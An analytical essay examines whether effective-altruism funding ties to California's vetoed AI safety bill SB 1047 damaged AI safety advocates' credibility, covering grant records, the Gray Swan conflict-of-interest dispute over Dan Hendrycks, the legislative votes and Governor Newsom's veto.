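# Did SB 1047's ties to effective altruism cost the AI safety cause credibility?

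## SB 1047, its sponsors and the first press reports on their funding, 2023 to mid-July 2024

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harms. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat best known for his housing bills, introduced it. The legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. One of the groups behind the bill was the lobbying arm of a charity that had taken millions of dollars from the main funder of effective altruism, a movement that already had a bad reputation in parts of the technology industry. Opponents used this connection against the bill. The question is whether AI safety advocates lost credibility as a result, meaning that legislators, the industry, the press or the public became less inclined to think them competent and acting in good faith.

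### What the bill required

The bill's text changed a good deal over the year. The June version, summarized in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, as well as models made by further training one of these on a large scale. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, it could not release the model. Outside audits would begin in 2028. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding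 labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the computing threshold matched the one in President Biden's executive order on AI.

### The sponsors and their money

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a sponsor is an outside group that helps draft and promote it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. Critics focused on the CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco research nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks. The other two were Encode Justice, a youth movement that campaigns for "safe and equitable AI", and Economic Security Project Action (listed in the committee papers as Economic Security California Action), a progressive nonprofit that works mostly on economic issues.

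Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. Much of its money goes to global health and animal welfare, but part of the movement prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the grant-maker most closely associated with EA. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of its funds. By October 2023, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harms from future AI models, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

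In July 2024, Pirate Wires, a technology outlet critical of the bill, put Open Philanthropy's support for CAIS at around $10 million, but the grant records show a higher total. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists four awards. Two of them date from early 2023, according to *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* and *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*, both published by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

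| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | General support ("exit grant") |
| Total | $12,485,288 | |

Without the October 2023 award, the sum is $10.6 million, which is probably where the figures near $10 million come from. Open Philanthropy made that award about four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, and called it an "exit grant" that would give CAIS about one year of operating support. The funder was therefore already ending its support when the bill was introduced, although its last grant could still have been funding CAIS during most of the debate over the bill.

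All of this money went to the charity. The Action Fund is a separate 501(c)(4) organization. Under US tax law, it can lobby far more than a charity can and does not have to publish its donors. It is unclear who funded it. It is also unclear who funded the other two sponsors, and none of the four grants went to them.

The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another EA-linked funder of CAIS. Lawyers for the bankrupt exchange told the court in October 2023 that CAIS had received $6.5 million between May and September 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous effective altruist donor and had said he was making his fortune in order to give it away. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted him of fraud. People who had barely heard of EA now associated it with his theft of customers' deposits.

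On November 17, 2023, two weeks after the verdict, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Two of the directors who voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had connections to EA, and many people in the industry concluded that a clique of AI pessimists had nearly destroyed the most valuable startup in the field. Toner later said the board removed Altman because he had been dishonest with it. Whatever the real reason, by 2024, before SB 1047 existed, anyone in Silicon Valley who wanted to discredit an AI safety proposal could do a fair amount of damage by calling it an EA project.

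In July 2023, when Hendrycks became an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, VentureBeat reported that he had told the Boston Globe he "was never an EA adherent, even if he brushed up against the movement". He also held that AI safety can be a discipline separate from EA. Critics found this hard to reconcile with his funding and his participation in a program run by 80,000 Hours, an EA career-advice group. But many researchers take EA grants without sharing the movement's wider commitments, so his denial may have been accurate. It is at least consistent with the label having been unwelcome well before he had a bill to defend.

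### Politico's two reports from Washington

The first prominent articles about EA money in AI policy were about Washington, not California. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) summarized the report as saying that the fellows were directly influencing AI policy and that critics feared the network behind them would steer Washington toward long-term risks. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation picked up the story, called Open Philanthropy "left-wing" and reported that the fellows were placed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy funds.

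In February 2024, Bordelon reported in Politico's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that CAIS and the Center for AI Policy had both registered their first lobbyists in late 2023 and had each spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of the year. He traced their money to Open Philanthropy and to Lightspeed Grants, which is backed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. He also reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had helped draft Biden's executive order, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Critics in the article called the lobbying effort a smokescreen, arguing that talk of apocalypse raises barriers against smaller AI firms and draws attention away from job losses and discrimination.

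The money was real, but the article implied that $100,000 a quarter was alarming without giving readers much to compare it with. The Technoskeptic's *Once You See the Big Tech Bias* made this complaint at length. It calculated that the two groups' spending, scaled up to a full year and with the Future of Life Institute's added, came to a little under $1 million. It compared this with the $957 million that CNBC had reported as the 2023 lobbying total of organizations that lobbied on AI, among other subjects. Assuming that a fifth of that total went on AI, the magazine estimated that these organizations outspent the three groups by about 200 to one.

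The one-fifth share is a guess, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But even if only 2 percent of the $957 million concerned AI, industry would still have outspent the safety groups by about 20 to one. Corporations and corporate-aligned trade groups also hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations*.

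Politico also covered the other side. Later in the spring of 2024, Bordelon wrote about a loosely coordinated campaign to persuade Congress that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger. IBM and Meta led the campaign, and Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz joined it. Several lawmakers had become less interested in the danger. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI, now wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent. This is some of the better evidence that legislators had become less receptive to AI safety advocates before July 2024. But Lieu was a member of Congress talking about federal law, and his complaint was that the threat was vague. It did not involve SB 1047 or its sponsors' funding.

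The October funding article appeared before Wiener had introduced SB 1047, and the February one was about registered lobbyists in Washington, so neither was an attack on the bill. No Politico article from before the veto seems to call SB 1047 itself EA-funded. But the two articles gave the bill's opponents a story about billionaires and doomsayers that they could reuse in Sacramento once CAIS became active there.

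### Who paid for the lobbying, and who wrote the bill

Critics of SB 1047 tended to conflate several claims. The newsletter From the New World described the AI policy groups of the period as led by "doomers", a hostile label for people who think advanced AI may cause human extinction. It said the EA community had supplied most of these groups' people and money, and called Hendrycks "the intellectual driving force behind SB 1047". Together, these statements suggest that EA bought the bill, which would be true only if an EA funder paid for CAIS, EA money paid for the lobbying, and EA people wrote the text.

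The grant records settle the matter of CAIS. Open Philanthropy gave it $12.5 million, and the FTX money came on top.

The evidence linking Open Philanthropy's money to the lobbying is indirect. Most of the money was general support, which a charity can spend largely as it sees fit, and from April 2023 the grant descriptions list "advocacy" among CAIS's activities (the November 2022 one mentions only technical research and field-building). A grant that covers researchers' salaries also frees other income for other uses. But CAIS set up a separate organization, not named in the grants, for the policy work, and the only lobbying figure Politico gave was for Washington in 2023. It would be surprising if EA money had not helped the campaign for SB 1047 in some way, but how much it helped, and by what route, is unknown.

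Critics made their strongest claim about who wrote the bill. Pirate Wires wrote that the Action Fund wrote it "in all but name". Its main evidence was a May 2024 interview with Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, but Calvin had described a smaller role. He said that Wiener had already announced in 2023 that he wanted to legislate on AI safety, and then approached the three sponsors for help developing the idea. By Calvin's account, the sponsors gave technical advice and suggested amendments, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. After hearing from Calvin, Pirate Wires later revised its chronology to say that Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS set up the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor.

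Calvin had good reason to play down his employer's part, so his word alone should not carry too much weight, but some of what he said can be checked. According to the bill's entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, Wiener introduced a preliminary "intent bill", SB 294, in September 2023 and SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, which fits the order of events Calvin gave. The text also kept changing after the sponsors' first work on it. *SB 1047* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, describes the April version, which had no $100 million threshold and covered any model that could be expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. The cost threshold had been added by June. The Assembly committee then proposed amendments that would remove an exemption for models that developers had judged safe, put the new state regulator under a board, and require outside audits from 2028.

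Nobody disputes that CAIS did much to shape the bill. Fortune (2024) reported in November that Hendrycks had played "a big role in drafting" it, and he testified for it before a legislative committee on July 2. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which is close to the EA movement and drew on anonymous supporters of the bill, credited the three sponsors with much of the bill's detail. It traced CalCompute, the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, to Economic Security Project Action, which it joked "isn't part of our conspiracy". The same post said that a friend of the blog's author had explained AI risk to a state senator, apparently Wiener, some months before he took up the cause. This is more useful to the critics than anything in Pirate Wires. The New York Times reported that Wiener picked up the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco.

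People in or near the EA world probably helped to interest Wiener in the subject, and an organization with EA funding then helped him write the bill. That is a good deal of influence, but it is also roughly what a sponsor does in Sacramento, where trade associations and unions routinely bring legislators draft language. Two of the bill's three sponsors came from youth activism and progressive economics.

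### The label reaches the bill

The press had connected SB 1047 to EA by early June. In a June 5 Semafor story, *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, Quach (2024) described Hendrycks as one of the bill's chief backers and CAIS as "part of the effective altruism movement", with millions in donations from Moskovitz. The story was mainly about Donald Trump and Elon Musk, with EA as background. The industry objections she reported concerned the bill's content, above all a developer's responsibility for versions of its model that other people had modified.

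Fortune followed on July 15 with *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024). Goldman introduced Hendrycks as an xAI adviser whose nonprofit "is funded by Open Philanthropy", which she called well known for its ties to "the controversial Effective Altruism (EA) movement". She also quoted Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, who had replied "EA just doing EA things" to a post listing EA-affiliated organizations that supported the bill.

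Tan did not say what was wrong with EA, and he evidently expected his followers to know already. His remark is good evidence that the label worked as an insult in his circle, but weak evidence that the bill had reduced anyone's trust, because Y Combinator was already campaigning against it and Tan gave no sign of having thought well of these groups before.

Most of the opponents in Goldman's article objected to the bill's text. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's AI research group Google Brain, told her that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI but this was not one of them. Others said that the bill was vague, that it regulated models when it should regulate their uses, and that developers would have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an AI company with a reputation for taking safety seriously, thought the bill came too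 early. Hendrycks had told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". If he was right, the EA connection gave them an argument against the bill but did not change their position on it.

Legislators showed little sign of minding who funded the sponsors. The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May, three months after Politico's article on CAIS and its billionaire backers. In June the Assembly committee's synopsis named the three sponsors without mentioning their funders, and the committee told critics that the bill's requirements were "not onerous". On July 16, the day after Goldman's article, the AI security company Gray Swan launched publicly with Hendrycks among its co-founders. Opponents could now point to a possible private profit as well as to ties with effective altruism.

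## The Gray Swan conflict-of-interest dispute, July 2024

Until Gray Swan launched, the public had no easy way of knowing that Hendrycks owned part of it. The company had operated without publicity while he helped draft SB 1047 and campaigned for it. Within three days of the launch, he faced a published accusation that he could profit from the bill. Six days after that, he agreed to give up his shares.

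### From the testimony to the divestment

Hendrycks testified for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2. Pirate Wires reported the testimony but did not say whether he told the committee about Gray Swan. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists an amended version of the bill dated July 3, which was the current version during the dispute.

Gray Swan launched on July 16 with two products, Shade and Cygnet. Critics on X then suggested that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest. He replied on July 17 that the bill's audits were more like those of the accounting firm PwC ("did you actually do the stuff you said you did") than a verdict on quality ("was your testing good enough?"). He added that Gray Swan did not intend to offer such audits, and that as an adviser he was not involved in any such work.

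In *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, published in Pirate Wires on July 19, Gorrell (2024) argued that Hendrycks had helped create a market that his own company could sell to. Gorrell added that Hendrycks would gain a great deal of power over the industry if Gray Swan's tools became the standard way to judge whether a model was safe. Gorrell called the replies on X "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst", but did not accuse Hendrycks of breaking any law.

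Gray Swan (2024) responded on July 25 by announcing that Hendrycks would divest his entire financial stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. The company took no position on SB 1047. It said it was not a compliance auditor and would not become one, and that its business did not depend on the bill.

### How Gray Swan could have profited

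Under the July 3 text, a developer's safety protocol had to identify specific tests and the results that would give "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place before release. Its annual compliance certificate had to describe the testing behind it and give contact details for any outside parties the developer had relied on to check its compliance.

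The independent auditor, required from 2028, would report each year on what the developer had done to comply, any violations, and its internal controls.

Shade automatically attacked a customer's model to find inputs that made it misbehave. A developer could have used the results to meet the testing requirement and later shown them to the auditor. Cygnet, a language model that Gray Swan had trained to resist such attacks, fits the accusation less well, because a company spending more than $100 million on its own model has little use for somebody else's. Such a company might still have paid for the methods behind Cygnet to meet the safeguards requirement.

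The bill could have increased demand for Gray Swan's work, but it did not require anyone to buy an outside tool. Developers could do their own testing, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. There were also very few potential customers. The committee described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", and only a handful of very large companies were likely to build one in the first years. Still, those companies could have paid well, and other governments might have copied the law.

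Gorrell noted that Gray Swan already had a contract worth about £129,000 with the UK government, and suggested that this put the company in a good position to sponsor similar legislation there. But the contract is at least as useful to the defense, because it shows that Gray Swan could find customers without SB 1047.

### Testing the two sides

Hendrycks was mostly right about the audits. Checking a company's compliance steps and internal controls is work accountants do. But the audit covered compliance with the whole section of the bill, including the requirement that a developer's tests be sufficient to give reasonable assurance. It is hard to see how an auditor could sign off on that without some view of whether the testing was good enough. Hendrycks had said only that the audits were more like one type than the other, so his statement was not false, but the bill's text was less clear-cut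 than he made it sound.

Gorrell replied that a firm like PwC would still need data from a tool like Shade. The data could instead come from a developer's own tests, but he had found a real gap in Hendrycks's defense, which addressed only audits when testing was the likelier source of income. Gray Swan's later statement had the same gap, apart from a general assurance that the business did not depend on the bill. A law can increase a product's sales even if the company did not design the product with that law in mind.

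Gorrell also pointed out that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", while on X he had called himself an adviser. This criticism is fair, because Hendrycks's critics were asking about his financial interest and he had left out "Co-founder", the part of his title that suggests one. Gorrell was less convincing when he objected that Hendrycks had denied only a plan to offer audits. Nobody can promise much more than that about a company's future, although Gray Swan did go further eight days later.

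Pirate Wires made two corrections to the article. The original article said that the Frontier Model Division, the regulator the bill would create, could designate the outside auditors. This claim was probably based on the June version of the bill, in which the Division would have accredited them. The July 3 amendments removed accreditation and left the Division to issue guidance on how to conduct an audit.

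The correction matters because accreditation was the most obvious way for a regulator to steer business toward a favored firm. The article still suggested that Hendrycks could end up "controlling the mechanism by which those standards are enforced". Under the bill, the attorney general would enforce the safety rules, and the Labor Commissioner could also sue over violations of employees' whistleblower rights. An influential testing company might have shaped the guidance, but that would have been far less than control over enforcement. The other correction concerned how CAIS came to set up its Action Fund, not Gray Swan.

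The Assembly committee added the audits to the bill in June, among its own amendments. This makes it less likely that Hendrycks wrote the clause with Gray Swan in mind, though it does not rule out his influence, since sponsors often have a say in such amendments. The legislature brought the audits forward to 2026 in the amendments of August 19, after Hendrycks had announced that he was giving up his stake.

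### The size of the stake

Gray Swan did not put a value on the shares or say whether anyone would pay Hendrycks for them. The figure most likely to mislead people comes from Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, who was sympathetic to Hendrycks. He wrote after the veto that Hendrycks "gave away ~$20 million in AI company equity" because trolls had tried to turn it into a conflict of interest. After readers questioned this, Alexander added a footnote conceding that it was confusing and that the Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount". The $20 million was equity in Elon Musk's xAI, which Hendrycks said he had turned down.

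A profile in TIME reported that Hendrycks held no equity in xAI and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. Because he refused xAI shares, he never had a stake in the company to disclose, whereas he held his Gray Swan shares while working on the bill and gave them up under pressure.

Hendrycks's refusal of $20 million supports Alexander's view that he was not motivated by money. If he turned down that much, he is unlikely to have shaped a state law to benefit a much smaller holding in a startup. But the refusal also makes his Gray Swan stake harder to excuse, because he plainly understood that equity in an AI company would look like a conflict of interest.

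### What the opponents stood to gain

Opponents of SB 1047 had financial interests too, some of them much larger. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener in an August 2 letter that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms. It cited these investments as evidence of its expertise, but they also made its financial stake clear to readers. It added that several startups it had funded had raised well over $100 million to train models, so by its own account the bill could apply to companies it partly owned.

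The firm objected to the audits in particular. It argued that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to apply and that startups would find the process burdensome. It also predicted that the bill would soon cover many startups. If so, Gray Swan's potential market was bigger than the Assembly committee's description implies, and the conflict of interest was more serious. Hendrycks had little to gain if the bill would affect only a few very large companies, as some supporters said.

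The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li is the closer comparison. In a Fortune article on August 6, *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...*, Li (2024) argued that the bill would hurt universities, open-source developers and "little tech". She had recently founded a startup, World Labs, but neither the article nor its author note mentioned it. A mid-July news story, *The 'godmother of AI' has a new startup already worth $1 billion*, had already reported on the company and named Andreessen Horowitz among its backers. According to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*, the company raised $230 million in initial funding, with Andreessen Horowitz as one of three lead investors.

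The bill would have covered World Labs only if the company trained an extremely expensive model. It had enough money that it might eventually have done so, but Li's possible loss was about as speculative as Hendrycks's possible gain.

In *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, the journalist Lovely complained that members of Congress had cited Li's Fortune article against the bill without mentioning her company either. Lovely had his own allegiance, since Astral Codex Ten describes him as an effective altruist, but his complaint about the article was accurate.

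Supporters of the bill brought up Li's startup again when Newsom, after his veto, chose her to help lead a group on AI safeguards. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, a news report from the days after the veto, included her reply that it would be "ironic" to design safeguards without the experts who are building AI. She argued that if startup founders and academics had a conflict of interest in taking part, so did Big Tech's leaders, and theirs was the biggest.

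That is a reasonable argument for letting people with a stake in a policy take part in shaping it, and Hendrycks could have made the same argument. It does not explain why the Fortune article didn't mention World Labs.

Hendrycks still had more to answer for than Li in one respect, because he had helped write the bill and she had written an opinion piece about it. Even a small stake could also do him more harm than a large portfolio did Andreessen Horowitz. People expect a venture capital firm to protect its investments, so the firm lost little by admitting to them. Hendrycks directed a charity and was asking legislators to restrain an industry for the public's sake, so he needed them to believe that he had no financial motive.

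### What the divestment settled

Having given up his shares, Hendrycks would not have gained from owning part of Gray Swan if SB 1047 had become law and the company had prospered. In November 2024 he became an adviser to the data-labeling company Scale AI for $12 a year. He told Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, that he had no equity in Scale AI or through his other advisory roles.

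The late disclosure was a separate problem that divesting could not fix. The Senate voted on the bill in May and Hendrycks testified in July, both before the launch made his stake public. He gave up the stake only after critics noticed it. If he had given it up when he started work on the bill, Gorrell would have had much less to write about.

Later accounts mostly left this out and repeated the weaker charge. In a paragraph on the affair, Goldman called Hendrycks an investor in a company that made tools to audit AI risks, and reported critics' claim that the bill would require companies to use auditing tools. The July text required tests and an auditor, but did not require companies to buy a tool. She also reported the divestment, but did not discuss when he had disclosed the stake. Prometheus Root, an anonymous profile site, lists the episode under "Controversies", mentions the divestment,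 and calls Gray Swan a "model-auditing startup". Neither account includes the company's denial that it was an auditing business.

The complaint about timing came up in the comments on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. One commenter, who found the whole post unsympathetic, wrote that Hendrycks "was caught with his hand in the cookie jar" and only then divested. Another objected to the word "trolls", since the critics might simply have been pointing out a real conflict of interest. Two comments are weak evidence of public opinion, but this was one of the friendlier audiences for an AI safety advocate, and Alexander's attempt to present the divestment as proof of incorruptibility made at least these two readers more suspicious.

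Prominent opponents could argue against SB 1047 without citing the affair. Less than two weeks after the divestment, Li called the bill "well-meaning" but attacked it over developers' liability, open-source software and academic research. She did not mention Hendrycks or Gray Swan.

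## Passage, veto and public opinion, August 2024 to early 2025

In August 2024, critics of the bill's ties to effective altruism shifted their focus from Hendrycks to Wiener himself. Shortly before the Assembly's final vote, Pirate Wires published *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, in which the policy analyst Dean Ball asked why a San Francisco politician who hoped for a seat in Congress would defy the technology industry over one bill. Ball argued that effective altruists had influenced Wiener for years and that he now sided with them against almost everyone else.

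### Ball's case against Wiener

Ball argued that nearly every interested party outside the EA community opposed the bill. He listed hundreds of academics, the venture capitalists, most startup founders, Big Tech and several Democrats in Congress, including the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. He compared Wiener, who had turned to CAIS, unfavorably with the US Senate, which had invited more than 150 people of differing views to a series of forums on AI. A Senate working group then largely advised against rushing into heavy regulation of models.

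Ball cited housing policy to show that the relationship was an old one. Open Philanthropy was an early funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for more homebuilding and counts Wiener among its champions. By Ball's figures, Open Philanthropy had given the movement about $5 million, including $500,000 that had gone to the nonprofit California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills, which became law in 2021.

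The connection is real but only weakly supports the argument. The money went to a nonprofit, not to Wiener, and agreeing with a funder about apartment buildings does not commit anyone to its views on AI. Ball also offered a second explanation that doesn't involve effective altruists. He wrote that Wiener and his colleagues think Congress will never regulate technology, so California has to do it instead. Wiener had said much the same about net neutrality.

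A bigger problem with using the article as evidence of lost credibility is that, if Ball was right, the EA community had plenty of credibility with the bill's author, the most important person in the story. The connection did damage only if other people noticed it and trusted the bill less because of it, and Ball gave no example of anyone who had.

The bill's support was also wider than Ball allowed, at least by the end. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers in the world, endorsed it, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Ball acknowledged Hinton and Bengio as part of "a handful of academics". Anthropic gave more qualified approval after the legislature adopted some of the amendments it had proposed. On August 21 it told Newsom that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden", according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved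 AI safety bill*. Ball called the startups on the safety side "often EA-aligned", so he might have discounted Anthropic's support, but that objection would hardly apply to SAG-AFTRA.

The Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that opposed the bill, took a position similar to Ball's. After the veto, one of its writers again stressed that CAIS had links to Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Tallinn, presumably naming Bankman-Fried first on purpose because he had been convicted of fraud.

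### The votes

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, six weeks after Gray Swan's launch. The official vote, recorded in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), was 48–16. Another 13 members who had answered that morning's roll call did not vote on the bill, which has the same effect as voting no because a bill needs 41 ayes to pass. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* reported the vote as 41–9 and CalMatters (2024) reported it as 48–15, probably from running totals before the final tally. The Senate, which had approved an earlier version 32–1 in May, accepted the Assembly's changes on August 29.

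Opposition had grown since May, and seven of the 16 noes came from Democrats. This doesn't show that the publicity about Hendrycks cost the bill votes, because the two chambers have different members and prominent Democrats in Congress had come out against the bill in the meantime. Two Republicans voted for it. One of them, Devon Mathis, said before the vote that "you have to put guardrails" on developers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

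Speaker Robert Rivas also voted for the bill, nine days after two members of Congress wrote to him asking the legislature to reject it. If the Gray Swan affair changed any votes in Sacramento, it changed too few to stop the bill from passing.

### The opponents' stated reasons

The most influential written objections came from Congress. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She argued that the science of AI safety was too immature to support legal requirements, because the standards and tests the bill relied on did not yet exist. She feared that developers would stop releasing open-source models if they could be liable for what other people did with them. She also thought the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" while neglecting misinformation,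 discrimination and lost jobs.

Eight California Democrats, including Lofgren, made similar points to Newsom on August 15. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* quoted passages about immature methods, hypothetical risks, open-source software and the state's economy. Government Technology quoted the members admitting it was "somewhat unusual" for them to comment on a state bill. On August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Speaker Rivas. They welcomed the latest amendments but said the bill still lacked a basis in evidence and that AI safety was a matter for federal law.

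Lofgren did not mention effective altruism, the sponsors' funding or Hendrycks in either of these letters, and the quoted passages from the eight members' letter do not mention them either. She told Wiener she was confident of his good intentions. Pelosi was blunter, calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in a statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

Lofgren's complaint about existential risk is relevant to EA because that risk is what the AI wing of the movement cares about. In a footnote to the Rivas letter, she and Eshoo cited congressional testimony by Emily Bender, a linguist and well-known critic of talk about AI catastrophe, as contradicting the bill's assumptions. But Lofgren was disagreeing with an idea, and she would presumably have made the same objection if the bill had come from a sponsor with no EA money.

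Companies and academics also argued about the text:

- OpenAI held that national security risks, such as help with making biological weapons, belonged with the federal government, according to Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*.
- Fei-Fei Li, in her Fortune article, argued that developers would avoid building on models that the bill's shutdown requirement could disable.
- The signatories of NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), organized by a technology trade association, called the harms "entirely theoretical".

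None of these reasons concerns the sponsors. Kohler, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, surveyed the whole dispute two weeks after the vote and did not mention EA, CAIS, Hendrycks or the issue of who funded SB 1047's backers.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power without considering whether anyone was using them in a high-risk setting. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He too did not mention EA, the funding or Hendrycks.

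Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He could have vetoed the bill without conceding any of this. He came closest to criticizing the people behind it when he insisted that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science". Wiener replied in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that leading AI experts had crafted the bill and that any suggestion it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd".

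### Newsom's likely motives

People's stated reasons are weak evidence of their motives, particularly in politics. If Newsom did distrust the sponsors, he had nothing to gain by writing it down. Doing so would have insulted Wiener and the many legislators who had voted for the bill, while objecting to computing thresholds would not. Distrust can also lead to sincere objections, because someone who has heard that a bill comes from "doomers" may read it less charitably.

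Andreessen Horowitz took a milder tone in its formal letter than its co-founder later did on X. On August 2, the firm told Wiener it was confident he meant to protect Californians, which it called "a laudable goal". After the veto, co-founder Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom on X for choosing growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", Roll Call reported.

So the opponents' silence about EA is weak evidence. Reporting on what Newsom stood to lose by signing is better evidence. Politico's account, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, described several strong motives for the veto that had nothing to do with the sponsors. California's budget depends heavily on income tax from wealthy technology workers and investors. Ron Conway, an investor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, opposed the bill, and opponents had hired lobbying firms with ties to the governor. Catie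 Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, said that anyone considering a run for president would be scared of angering technology donors.

Pelosi, who is close to Newsom, also intervened against the bill. Wiener wanted her seat in Congress, and many people saw her intervention as an attempt to weaken him before a contest with her daughter.

Politico mentioned effective altruism once, to describe the Center for AI Policy, which was not a sponsor of the bill. This omission is more significant than Kohler's because Politico had made EA's money a national story in 2023, so it knew the angle and had a strong incentive to use it if sources were talking about it.

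Newsom had also resisted technology bills that did not come from AI safety groups. According to Politico, he had used similar arguments about competitiveness against restrictions on self-driving trucks. Another 2024 AI bill, AB 2930, would have outlawed discriminatory AI in areas such as housing and insurance. KQED reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against it, along with nearly 100 companies from other industries. A Senate committee narrowed it to employment, and its author withdrew it. The bill failed before reaching the governor, although critics had no obvious way to blame it on effective altruists.

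The EA connection may still have made the veto a little easier. CAIS was a research nonprofit without a large membership, so Newsom risked less by disappointing it than he would have by disappointing a big union. But the problem there was limited political influence more than a lack of trust, and the actors' support partly made up for it.

### Reactions to the veto

Three days after the veto, Robertson (2024) came closest to saying that EA had been harmed, in the Politico newsletter *What Gavin Newsom just did to the global AI debate*. He called the veto the latest of several setbacks for people who believed that human-level AI was near and needed guarding against. Because Newsom had criticized the bill for ignoring how people use AI, Robertson expected California's next attempt at regulation to address present-day problems such as privacy, copyright and labor. He wrote that this would be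 "another unwelcome blow to the effective altruism community".

Robertson described a loss of influence but did not attribute it to the sponsors' funding or to Hendrycks. His list of setbacks also included departures from OpenAI and an attack by Meta's Nick Clegg on former British prime minister Rishi Sunak for worrying too much about existential risk. The prediction also turned out to be wrong, since Wiener's next AI safety law, SB 53, again dealt with the most advanced models.

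Samuel Hammond, an economist at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, told Robertson that EA was "certainly on a back foot, but nothing it can't recover from". Hammond had opposed SB 1047 but came to support it after the August amendments. He thought the veto was a serious defeat because the bill required so little and had failed anyway. This is a reasonable worry for AI safety advocates, but it concerns their political strength rather than their credibility, since a group can lose to a richer opponent without becoming less believable.

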